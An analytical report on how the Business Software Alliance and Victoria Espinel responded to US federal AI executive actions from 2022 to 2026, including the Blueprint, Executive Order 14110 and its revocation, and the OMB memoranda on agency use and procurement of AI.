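# Victoria Espinel and the Business Software Alliance on US federal AI executive actions, 2022 to 2026

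## Who speaks for BSA, and what does it want from federal AI policy?

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is the trade association of companies that make software for other businesses. It is based in Washington and lobbies governments in the United States, Europe and Asia. In its statements from 2022 to 2024, it called itself "BSA | The Software Alliance". Victoria Espinel is its chief executive. From October 2022 on, the administrations of Joe Biden and then Donald Trump set much of US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) by executive action, through orders, memoranda and plans from the White House and its offices rather than Congress. BSA responded to these documents as they appeared. Its members sell a good deal of the AI that companies and federal agencies use, and by 2023 BSA was asking Congress to regulate some of it.

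Espinel came to AI policy from trade and intellectual property, where she had worked for presidents of both parties before leading BSA. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Victoria A. Espinel*, she was the first chief US trade negotiator for intellectual property and innovation from 2005 to 2007, under George W. Bush, and the Senate unanimously confirmed her in 2009 as Barack Obama's adviser on intellectual property. Her official BSA biography, *Victoria A. Espinel*, describes her in the second post as the first White House "IP Czar". She also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, a body of outside experts that advises the president, and chaired its working group on international matters. She was still a member when she testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2023; Espinel (2023), in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, noted that she was speaking for BSA, not the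 committee.

Officers other than Espinel make many of BSA's statements on federal AI policy. Shaundra Watson, then BSA's director of AI policy, gave its response to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on the day the White House released it (BSA, 2022). In *Testimony of Aaron Cooper*, Cooper (2021) spoke to a House task force on AI as vice president for global policy. Kate Goodloe, a managing director, testified on White House AI policy in December 2023, and Craig Albright, the senior vice president for US government relations, presented the agenda for 2024. These officers draw on common texts. *Testimony of Kate Goodloe* (Goodloe, 2023), for example, repeats Espinel's requests to Congress almost word for word and cites her for them. Each statement gives BSA's position, but the praise, emphasis and omissions are the named officer's own, so Watson's words are not evidence of what Espinel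 said.

### What the members sell

In September 2023 BSA listed 39 members, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and Workday. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, joined in July 2024. In its announcement, BSA (2024) also named Cohere, another developer of language models, and the accountancy firm EY as members that had joined in the past year. By 10 July 2026, when Watson signed a letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) counted 44 members. Google, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic are on neither list. Most of the listed companies sell AI as part of another product, such as payroll, customer records or document management, though OpenAI and Cohere sell the models themselves.

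That business explains most of what BSA asks for. In 2023, Espinel's case for regulation was largely economic. She argued that companies in every industry want AI, but "will only adopt AI-powered products and services that they trust". A bank that is unsure whether a lending tool discriminates will put off buying it, and a law that requires the seller to check gives the bank some reassurance. Espinel openly presented the same law as a way to protect consumers and increase sales.

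The federal government is also a difficult customer. Goodloe counted at least six separate changes under way in the rules for selling information technology to agencies, from cloud security approvals to cyber incident reporting. She said that nobody was coordinating them and that any one could force a vendor to revisit its contract terms and how it maintains its product. Two months later, BSA's *Year of Action* (2024) put the number at eight.

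BSA is also worried about state law. BSA (2024) put the growth in state AI legislation during 2023 at 440 per cent, and the 2026 letter asks for a national standard with preemption, so that federal law would displace the corresponding state rules. BSA's *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime in SB 827* (2026), a letter signed by policy director Meghan Pensyl about a Maryland chatbot bill, shows most clearly how much regulation BSA will accept. The bill would have imposed strict liability, under which a company may owe damages for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Pensyl wanted lawmakers to give each company clear duties and hold it liable when it fails in them. She also opposed letting individuals sue, and would have left enforcement to the state attorney general alone. There is a fair argument for this, since much of the harm an AI system does depends on how the buyer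 uses it, but it is also the arrangement that lets a careful seller be most confident of never paying damages.

### Orders, memoranda and plans

An executive order is a directive from the president. Orders generally govern the actions of officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", according to the standard description, which a House committee wrote in 1957 and the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm, repeats in *Executive Orders* (2010). A later introduction from the Service, also titled *Executive Orders*, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power the president already holds. Where a statute supplies that power, an order can apply to companies directly. One part of Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 did this, using the Defense Production Act to make developers of certain very large models report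 to the government, though Goodloe observed that BSA knew of no existing model large enough to qualify.

Executive orders can also be short-lived. A valid order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president undoes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one policy through four presidencies. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's in January 2009. The case also shows how orders usually reach private companies indirectly, by setting conditions for doing business with the government.

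The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage, issues binding memoranda that tell agencies how to carry out a policy. These memoranda affect vendors through their federal contracts. OMB's November 2023 draft, for instance, called for agencies to apply its minimum safeguards to AI they bought as well as AI they built, and to include risk management terms in their purchase contracts. A company with no federal customers could ignore these requirements, but for Microsoft or Oracle there is little practical difference between such a memorandum and a law.

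A White House blueprint, plan or framework does not bind anyone. It may set out principles, as the 2022 Blueprint did, or recommend actions to others, as the Trump administration's National Policy Framework for AI did in March 2026. The American National Standards Institute's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-Led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026) quotes some of the framework's recommendations, including that Congress create no new federal body to regulate AI.

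BSA most often asked for a general duty on private companies to assess their high-risk AI. None of these instruments could have created that duty, because it requires a statute. Goodloe therefore told the House that Executive Order 14110, though ambitious, did not remove the need for Congress to act.

### The programme BSA brought to Washington

The core of that request dates from 8 June 2021, when BSA (2021) called on governments to require companies to perform impact assessments on high-risk uses of AI. Espinel said in the announcement that it was time "for industry to step forward" and help pass legislation. The same day, BSA published *Confronting Bias*, a guide to performing these assessments that it had developed over a year with member companies. The guide defines bias as a system systematically and unjustifiably giving worse results to members of particular demographic groups.

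An impact assessment, in the guide's account, identifies the risks of a system, estimates how much harm it could do, and documents what the company has done to reduce them. The guide follows a system from design through development to deployment, with more than 50 statements of things to do or record along the way, because bias can enter at each stage:

- In design, a team may choose to predict the wrong thing. Hospitals used a system that estimated patients' need for care from their past healthcare costs. Minority patients had had less access to care and so had cost less, and the system ranked them below healthier white patients.
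- In development, an innocent-looking input may stand in for a sensitive one. Whether a loan applicant owns a Mac or a PC helps to predict repayment, but it also correlates closely with race.
- In deployment, a sound system may meet people unlike those in its training data, or a user may put it to a purpose its makers never intended.

Under the guide, a tool that guesses which font a document uses may not need a full assessment, but a system that helps decide who gets credit or housing does. Company leaders should be accountable for the decision to go ahead with that kind of system.

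The weak point of BSA's approach, though probably an unavoidable one, is that the company under assessment chooses the standard for judging its own system. *Confronting Bias* cites at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and points out that no system can satisfy all of them at once, so a company must choose the measure that suits its system and write down why.

BSA also backed the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. The framework has four functions: "govern" (set policies and assign responsibility), "map" (work out where a system will operate and what could go wrong), "measure" (test for it) and "manage" (act on the results). BSA complained that the first draft offered little help to organisations preparing to use a system acquired from a vendor, or to vendors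 of general-purpose systems who cannot see how their customers use them. On the second draft, BSA asked for fuller guidance on impact assessments and on who does what. Voluntary guidance can become mandatory. Espinel reminded senators that NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework had been mandatory for federal agencies since 2017, and Goodloe wanted the AI framework to become central to federal purchasing for high-risk uses.

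In her September 2023 testimony Espinel argued that good practice documents, BSA's own included, were no longer enough. She asked Congress for a law under which companies that develop or use high-risk AI would have to

1. run risk management programmes,
2. carry out an impact assessment every year for each high-risk use, and
3. certify publicly that they had done both.

High-risk AI meant systems that determine a person's eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to public places. Espinel told the senators "Do not wait" when the European Union was close to finishing its own AI law. She testified about AI a second time that October, before a House subcommittee.

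The request was substantial, since it would have put legal duties on most of BSA's own members. But Espinel asked only for public certification, not publication of the assessments, and she proposed no outside audit and named no regulator to enforce the law. Her proposals centred on decisions about individuals. She listed cyberattacks and physical harm among the things nobody should do with AI, but did not ask for a separate duty to guard against them.

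Who would carry these duties depends on whether a company is a developer, which makes an AI system, or a deployer, which uses one. BSA has pressed this distinction on nearly every legislature it has addressed. Its main statement of the distinction, *AI Developers and Deployers* (2023), gives the example of a bank that sorts loan applications with another company's software. Similarly, if a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants and a retail chain uses the ranking to decide whom to interview, the firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. Under the paper's lists, the two would document different things.

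| The software firm (developer) | The retail chain (deployer) |
|---|---|
| What the tool is for, and its known limitations | What the chain means to use the ranking for |
| An overview of the training data | How it tells applicants about the tool |
| How the firm evaluated the tool before sale | How it evaluates the tool, where it does, and monitors it in use |
| Specific high risks, and steps to reduce them | Specific high risks, and steps to reduce them |

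If the software firm trained the tool on past hiring decisions, and past managers had passed over women, the fault is in data the retailer has probably never seen. *Confronting Bias* describes a British medical school that built an admissions system with this defect. If the retailer instead uses a score meant for warehouse staff to pick store managers, the software firm may never find out. Responsibility also depends on the product. The firm carries most of it if it ships the same fixed model to every customer. The two share it if the retailer retrains the model on its own records, and the retailer carries most of it if the firm builds a custom model from the retailer's data.

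The logic is sound up to a point, and privacy law has long made a similar split. It also suits companies that mostly sell AI, because the customer takes on the duties that come with use. By July 2026, BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* had added the "integrator", a company that builds someone else's model into its own application. If the hiring tool ran on a model from OpenAI, OpenAI would be the model's developer and the software firm would be an integrator. The software firm would have little direct view of how OpenAI had trained the model or what the retailer did with the tool.

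BSA carried the programme into its 2024 agenda, launched that February. It called first for laws requiring impact assessments for high-risk uses, and also for a national privacy law and simpler rules for government technology. Albright said the agenda showed how officials "can now act". Axios thought Congress was unlikely to act that year because of an election and fights over government funding, and expected the states and the White House to keep taking the lead.

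Colorado passed a law that year that largely followed the approach BSA had outlined. In *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), a set of slides for a state task force, BSA staff welcomed the law's focus on high-risk uses, its separate treatment of developers and deployers, its requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments, and its enforcement by the attorney general alone. They still wanted changes. They warned that the definition of high-risk AI could cover companies that don't make high-risk systems, and that the incident-reporting rules assumed developers stay in touch with their customers after a sale.

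## How did BSA judge the Blueprint, Executive Order 14110 and its revocation?

On 4 October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper about automated systems that could affect people's rights or their access to services. Digital Watch's *US White House publishes Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* lists the Blueprint's five principles: protection from unsafe systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative for people who need one. The White House called the government's first commitments "only a down payment" in its announcement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022).

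According to the White House's *About this Document*, the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". The White House also accepted that the principles might not suit some government uses of AI, including parts of law enforcement.

BSA applauded the Blueprint the day it was released. Shaundra Watson said it could build public trust in AI by "providing baseline expectations" for responsible development and use. Her short statement also made BSA's own request for impact assessments, which she called "a critical accountability mechanism," and recommended BSA's guide to performing them. She mentioned privacy and civil rights in general terms but did not discuss the Blueprint's five principles, so the statement gives little idea of which ones BSA would have accepted as law.

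The US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American business in general, was much less friendly. In a statement that day, Jordan Crenshaw warned that some of the recommendations, if policymakers turned them into rules, "could handcuff America's ability to compete on the global stage" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). Crenshaw thought the definition of "automated systems" was so broad that basic computing might face the same oversight as a complex decision system. In a letter of 17 October, the Chamber complained that the science office had issued only one request for information, which concerned biometrics (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). It also objected to the Blueprint's call to give independent evaluators, including journalists, "unfiltered access" to AI systems, because no agreed standards for auditing AI existed.

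BSA did not make the same complaint about process, at least in public. BSA (2022) had filed comments on the initiative that January, almost nine months before the release. BSA and the Chamber were closer on substance than their tone suggests, because both wanted AI policy to rest on the risk framework that NIST was then drafting. But the Chamber wanted that guidance to stay voluntary, while BSA had been asking since 2021 for laws that require impact assessments. The Blueprint went further than BSA ever had on outside evaluators, since under BSA's approach companies assess themselves. Watson did not address this difference. BSA risked little by applauding a document that was not binding, so its praise should not be given much weight.

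### What BSA liked in Executive Order 14110

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Unlike the Blueprint, it bound federal agencies. Kate Goodloe counted more than 40 federal entities with work to do under it. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who testified alongside her that December, counted about 150 requirements.

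BSA (2023) responded on the day of the signing, in a statement with no named speaker that still described the order as "forthcoming". BSA said the order "takes meaningful action on AI" and picked out a long list of things it liked:

- The government would promote the NIST framework in its own purchasing. BSA took some credit here, saying that its 2021 guide had helped NIST to develop the framework.
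- Officials would identify ways to authenticate content, so that people can tell where an image or recording came from and whether anyone has altered it.
- Agencies would try to attract AI talent and support research and training.
- Agencies would work out how existing civil rights laws apply to discrimination by AI. BSA said it had recommended this, and that the exercise would show where the law has gaps.
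- The United States would coordinate AI policy and standards with other countries.

It also welcomed work on secure software development, intellectual property and privacy-enhancing technology.

Goodloe gave more detail in her testimony to a House subcommittee on 6 December, and one of the "positive steps" she listed could lead to binding rules for industry. Biden had told the Department of Homeland Security to build the NIST framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Other officials were then to take steps towards making some or all of those guidelines compulsory. Goodloe welcomed the use of the framework as the basis for "new critical infrastructure obligations", so BSA was willing to praise a move from voluntary guidance to binding rules, at least where the rules would follow a text it already supported. She also welcomed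 a pilot programme to give researchers computing power, the use of AI to find and repair weaknesses in government software, and a new White House council to coordinate the work.

BSA's main reservation was that an executive order could not replace a statute. Enforcing existing laws was important, it said on 30 October, "but it is not enough". Congress still needed to require organisations that develop or use high-risk AI to check it systematically for bias. A rejected job applicant can already sue an employer for discrimination, but may never learn that a faulty scoring tool was the reason. The law BSA wanted would make companies look for such faults before anyone sued.

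NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, took nearly the opposite view. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order "a back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy" in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. Szabo argued that many regulations already covered AI and that Biden should have examined how to apply them. The Washington Times (2023) quoted a social media post in which NetChoice said red tape could block life-saving technologies and help China. On the day of Goodloe's hearing, NetChoice repeated the argument and urged Congress to scrutinise the order.

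These statements are a poor guide to what any one company thought, because a large technology company can fund both groups that support an order and groups that oppose it. According to Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023), Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to industry groups that had welcomed the order.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, supported the order more warmly than BSA did. EPIC (2023) called it a "landmark" and praised its provisions on algorithmic discrimination. It also highlighted the requirement that companies disclose safety test results to the government, which BSA's statement had not mentioned. Like BSA, EPIC thought the order was not enough without legislation. Its director, Alan Butler, said that without a strong privacy law there would be "no meaningful limits" on how companies collect and use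 personal data for AI. BSA put a national privacy law on its own agenda a few months later. On whether existing law was adequate, BSA's position was closer to EPIC's than to NetChoice's.

### The duties BSA would not judge

The reporting duties in section 4.2 were the parts of the order that applied most directly to private companies. Goodloe called them "notable and important obligations" and said their effects "will depend on their implementation", without saying whether BSA supported or opposed them.

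One set of duties concerned "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. A model would qualify if, for example, it made it much easier for a non-expert to produce a biological weapon, or if it could escape human control by deception. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring any company that was building such a model, or meant to, to report

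- its training activities and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers,
- who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and how they were secured, and
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power.

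Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had fast enough connections, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, it would reach the main threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though real training runs are slower.

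Separate duties concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies that rent out raw computing power, including BSA members such as Microsoft and Oracle. Commerce was to propose rules requiring these companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American computing power would have to pass on the same information, verify the identity of their foreign account holders, and keep records of names, addresses, payment methods and IP addresses.

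Other witnesses at the hearing took a position on the order, so Goodloe's neutrality was a choice. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, worried that the order might slow the government's own use of AI, and said that software had flourished because nobody needs permission to build an app. Yet he was "particularly impressed" by the order's focus on dual-use models and defended it as a reasonable exception. The transcript, in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), also shows Representative Gerald Connolly asking whether all five witnesses thought the order "a good start" and having the record show that they did. However, it prints spoken answers from only three witnesses, and not from Goodloe.

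Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican who favoured a hands-off approach, asked the witnesses whether they understood his fear that the order would hold back innovation. Goodloe replied that its effects would become clearer as agencies wrote the rules. Burlison said this sounded like finding out what is in a law after passing it. She answered that AI carries real risks and that thoughtful policy can increase trust in the technology. Her answers were evasive, but she had a point, because Commerce had not yet written the rules on foreign customers and their cost would depend on how they were drafted.

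BSA took a position once Commerce had drafted know-your-customer rules. In its comments of 25 April 2024, BSA (2024) said such rules "can play an important role" if they aimed at the most capable models, but it asked Commerce to rewrite much of the proposal. Commerce had combined Biden's order with one Donald Trump signed in January 2021 against foreign hackers who rent American servers, and BSA wanted Commerce to handle the two separately.

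BSA's most serious objection was that the draft rule conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars cloud providers from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The rule would have required providers to hand over names, payment details and facts about training runs without any of these. BSA added that providers often cannot see what customers are doing on their machines, and may have promised by contract not to look. It proposed that foreign customers report their own large training runs to the US government, and that providers only check that they had done so. That would ease the legal conflict, but the government would then depend on disclosures from the customers it wanted to watch.

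BSA also asked Commerce to replace a vague test based on "technical parameters of concern" with the order's figure of 10^26 operations. It conceded that a computing threshold would cover some harmless work and miss powerful smaller models. It wanted the rule to state clearly that it exempted ready-made software sold over the internet, the main business of many BSA members. It opposed criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison, arguing that civil fines of $250,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction, were enough.

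Commerce continued to work separately on the model and cluster reports. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed regular reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), with comments due by 11 October. Trump returned to office in January 2025.

### Revocation and replacement

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which revoked a batch of Biden's orders, as the White House (2025) noted in a letter to the Speaker of the House that March.

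Watson, by then a senior director of policy at BSA, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that agencies had finished much of the order's work before the revocation, including reports and recommendations. She said those items would probably stay in place unless agencies tried to replace them. The IAPP reported that unfinished rulemaking had stopped, along with the requirement that companies submit safety test results.

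Her qualification soon mattered. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Three senior White House officials were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action found to be an obstacle to the new policy, or propose doing so. Completed work could survive only if it passed this review. The Office of Management and Budget had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI, and the president's advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

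Aaron Cooper, now BSA's senior vice president for global policy, applauded the new order the same day. In the BSA (2025) statement, he said that, most importantly, it made "improving lives, the economy, and security" the overarching aim of American AI policy. His paraphrase is softer than the order, which names human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as its ends but sets a policy of dominance, a word Cooper did not use. He offered BSA's help with the action plan and complained of "a myriad of regulations and proposals" from federal agencies and all 50 states. He said the country would do better with "clear, consistent rules and direction at the national level".

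Cooper did not mention the revocation or the review. He also did not mention civil rights, the NIST framework or impact assessments by name, although he pointed to an earlier BSA policy document on responsible AI.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who helped develop the Blueprint while working at the White House, told the IAPP that the revocation would embolden companies to pause their adoption of safety measures and perhaps to resist working with safety institutes abroad. He said the technology industry had long asked for lighter regulation while arguing that companies could adopt good practice voluntarily, and that the revocation had begun "a live experiment" that would test this claim.

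His worry is most convincing for developers of the largest models, because the revocation ended their duty to report test results to the government. It is less convincing for the ordinary business software that most BSA members sell. Biden's order had never placed a general duty on those companies to assess their products, and other pressures remained. In *The Trump AI Executive Order* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out that developers still faced state and foreign laws, and that customers subject to those laws would keep pushing them for compliant systems. The firm advised companies that use AI to "stay the course" because the new order had not changed any of the laws that applied to them.

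### Could BSA consistently applaud both orders?

BSA's own statements support a charge of inconsistency. In October 2023 it credited Biden's order with recognising the need for "thoughtful rules for managing AI risks". Fifteen months later it applauded Executive Order 14179, which treated policies of that kind as barriers to innovation and directed officials to start dismantling them. Biden's order had been revoked separately three days earlier, but that does not excuse Cooper's silence about it, because Executive Order 14179 cites the revoked order by number and sets out how to unwind it. BSA had claimed one of the lost provisions, on civil rights law, as its own recommendation. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued that December, Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry", nearly the opposite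 of BSA's verdict in 2023.

In BSA's defence, it never gave Biden's order unqualified support. It praised particular provisions, withheld judgement on the reporting duties, and said from the first day that only Congress could complete the work. Its 2025 request for national rules fits that position. The revocation also did not cancel NIST's risk framework, which BSA valued, because NIST had published it nine months before Biden signed his order. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution told the IAPP that much of Biden's approach resembled the AI orders of Trump's first term, which had also asked agencies to use AI in trustworthy ways. In January 2025 BSA had little new policy to oppose, since most of Trump's order consisted of a goal, a review and a deadline for a plan.

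The defence shows that BSA did not contradict itself, since a group can welcome an order and later welcome a fresh start. But it does not explain what Cooper left out. In 2023 BSA had told Biden plainly that his order was not enough and had named the law it wanted instead, whereas in 2025 it asked Trump for "clear, consistent rules" without saying what they should require. BSA's members sell to the government, so it had an obvious reason not to begin with a complaint. Still, a president who wanted national rules mainly to remove state regulation could have agreed with all of Cooper's request.

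## What did BSA want changed in the rules for the government's own use of AI?

Executive Order 14110 also required OMB to write rules for the AI that agencies themselves use and buy. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, published a draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2023 (Young, 2023). OMB made the draft's approach binding on 28 March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10, which has the same title.

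*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024) required agencies to determine which of their AI uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. A use counted if the system's output was a principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects on rights or safety. An appendix listed uses that OMB presumed met this definition, but an agency could decide, after looking at the particular case, that a listed use did not.

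For each covered use, the agency had to do an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have it reviewed by someone who had not helped build it, and keep monitoring it. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to take further steps, such as checking for discrimination and telling people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. An agency that could not do all this by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year, and the agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or obstruct critical work.

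These duties fell on agencies rather than vendors. But an agency can't assess software it has bought without information from the vendor, so BSA's members had a strong interest in how much information agencies would need.

### The requests of 2023

BSA broadly liked the draft. Mitchell (2023), in *BSA Urges OMB to Lower AI Adoption Barriers*, quoted its comments as saying the memo "establishes a range of important risk management practices". Goodloe set out the changes BSA wanted in her House testimony of 6 December:

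- **Definitions.** All agencies should define rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI in the same way, with a focus on consequential decisions about individuals.
- **The NIST framework.** OMB should anchor its minimum practices in it, so that agencies would share one vocabulary for AI risk.
- **Impact assessments.** An agency's assessment should reflect its role in obtaining and using the system. An agency that buys a finished product knows much less about its design than one that builds its own.
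- **Documentation.** The requirements should allow for privacy, trade secrets and intellectual property.
- **Time.** The draft gave agencies until 1 August 2024 to comply or stop, which she thought too soon.
- **Contracts.** OMB should standardise purchasing requirements instead of having each agency write its own "tailored risk management requirements".

Goodloe also wanted OMB to coordinate the six changes to procurement rules that she had complained about. OMB was already leading the revision of FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services, and chaired the council responsible for the acquisition rules. The request was modest and sensible, because making a vendor rewrite the same contract several times doesn't make an agency any safer.

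BSA had also joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups in asking for 60 more days to comment. The Office of Management and Budget refused in its response to the public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), noting that it had received detailed comments even from groups that had asked for an extension.

### A benefits tool and a dam

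BSA's request on definitions would have changed the rules most. M-24-10's appendix presumed that AI was rights-impacting when it helped decide eligibility for important government services, such as disability benefits. It presumed that AI was safety-impacting when it controlled the safety-critical functions of dams or electrical grids, such as opening a dam's floodgates.

BSA's definition would cover the benefits tool, because the tool helps decide what happens to a particular applicant. This would change little, since OMB's own definition of rights-impacting AI already depended on decisions about specific people or organisations. But the floodgate system makes no decision about any individual. On a literal reading of BSA's request, both it and AI that balances the load on a power grid would fall outside the minimum practices, even though opening the floodgates at the wrong moment could flood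 a town.

Goodloe did not discuss dams or grids in this part of her testimony, and BSA may not have intended the result. She had welcomed separate safety obligations for critical infrastructure in another part of Biden's order. BSA wanted a narrower scope so that agencies could adopt low-risk tools quickly, and her main example was software that detects intrusions into government networks within seconds. That is a good reason to exempt harmless uses, but it does not justify leaving out physical safety.

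### What the final rules granted

Some commenters asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for an exhaustive list of covered uses focused on consequential decisions, which was close to what BSA had proposed. OMB rejected the idea without naming the commenters. It argued that AI was changing too fast, and that the risk of a use depended too much on its setting, for one list to fit every agency. OMB also kept its own minimum practices instead of building them on NIST's framework.

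BSA did better on its practical requests. Agencies got four more months to comply. If an agency made a reasonable effort but could not obtain the data behind a vendor's system, it could rely on a sufficiently detailed description from the vendor. OMB also promised to help agencies share templates and technical information about testing, after many commenters asked for a system that would let a vendor fill in a single form for all agencies.

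BSA did not want the AI checks folded into FedRAMP, however. FedRAMP examines the security of a cloud product, which stays much the same from one customer to the next, whereas the risk from AI depends on what it is used for. The same text summariser could condense newspaper articles in one office and medical evidence for a benefits claim in another.

M-24-10's provisions on purchasing were mostly recommendations, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asked the public for ideas on binding rules. BSA (2024) submitted comments on 25 April 2024. The request for ideas led to OMB's *M-24-18* (2024), which was released on 3 October. According to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024), *M-24-18* was meant to help agencies manage risk and performance, promote competition among vendors, and organise their purchasing.

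M-24-18 gave BSA some of the consistency it had wanted by setting common rules for how agencies buy AI. But the rules also placed considerable demands on vendors, because agencies had to include contract terms covering documentation, incident reports and the performance of new versions. Covington & Burling's *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2024) explains that the memorandum carried out a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, as well as Biden's order. Revoking the order therefore did not remove the need for rules.

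### The letter to Russell Vought

BSA wrote to Russell Vought, Trump's OMB director, on 12 March 2025, while OMB was revising both memoranda under Executive Order 14179. M-24-18's contract terms were due to apply to new solicitations from 23 March. Weber (2025) published extracts from the letter in *BSA Outlines Proposals for OMB on Federal AI Placement*. In them, BSA called for "streamlining the US government's process for both procuring and using AI systems" and for "robust governance measures", and said its proposals were consistent with Trump's order.

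The published summary of the letter (BSA, 2025) lists BSA's recommendations but explains only one of them. BSA gave its reasons for similar requests in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026), which addresses a proposed contract clause. Five of the 2025 requests would have directly affected oversight.

BSA wanted every agency to base its practices on a single risk framework developed by consensus, and to apply them only to high-risk uses with the greatest effect on Americans' lives. A vendor with 20 federal customers could then prepare one set of evidence for all of them. But a general framework could replace firm duties. NIST's framework, for example, helps an organisation decide what to measure but doesn't require anyone to switch a system off.

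BSA asked OMB to remove requirements that vendors disclose sensitive proprietary information. A vendor that gives an agency details of its model or training data has to trust the agency not to leak them. But the agency may need those details to learn, for example, that a benefits tool was trained on very few applications from people with rare conditions. Letting agency staff inspect such material under strict confidentiality would be better than removing the requirement.

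BSA wanted a narrower definition of a reportable incident, more time to report, and the same approach at every agency. In 2026 it argued that demands for daily updates take staff away from fixing the problem. It also wanted the reporting period to start when a company confirmed an incident, not when it first noticed something odd. Early reports are often wrong, but they give other agencies a chance to stop using the affected product.

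BSA wanted the rules to require agencies to notify a vendor and let it try to repair a faulty system before they stopped using it. This is fair to a vendor whose system can be fixed, and it spares the agency a sudden loss of service, but it is less fair to the people whose claims the system handles in the meantime. An agency could suspend the system immediately and still give the vendor time to keep the contract, but the summary has no such exception.

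BSA wanted the government to drop the expectation in M-24-18 that vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version. It objected that this "prevents the release of new versions that can improve performance". As stated, the argument is weak, because a better version should pass. Testing does cause delay, which matters for an urgent security patch, and BSA made that stronger argument in 2026 about advance notice of changes. But an update can raise a system's average accuracy and still make it worse for one group of applicants, and a test before release is the best chance to find out.

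BSA asked for some changes that would give the government more information, including open technical standards for showing where AI-generated content came from. But its summary contains no recommendation on discrimination or civil rights, although M-24-10 set detailed duties on both and BSA had spent years promoting checks for bias.

Six days before BSA's letter, a coalition of researchers and civil rights groups asked Vought to keep M-24-10's transparency and safety protections. In ACLU's *Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, and Memorandum M-24-10* (2025), the coalition singled out the public inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI. Like BSA, it appealed to American leadership in AI, arguing that the safeguards helped make the government's systems effective and trustworthy.

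### The rules of April 2025

OMB issued both replacements on 3 April 2025 (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025, *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*). M-25-21 governed the use of AI, and M-25-22 governed its purchase. Their release three weeks after BSA's letter does not show that the letter influenced them. Trump had ordered the revision in January, and the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025) presents the memoranda as the first public results of his order.

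The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, kept the basic procedure. Agencies still had to identify covered uses, apply minimum practices and stop any use that did not comply. They also kept their chief AI officers and public inventories. That supports Cameron Kerry's view that the two presidents' approaches had much in common.

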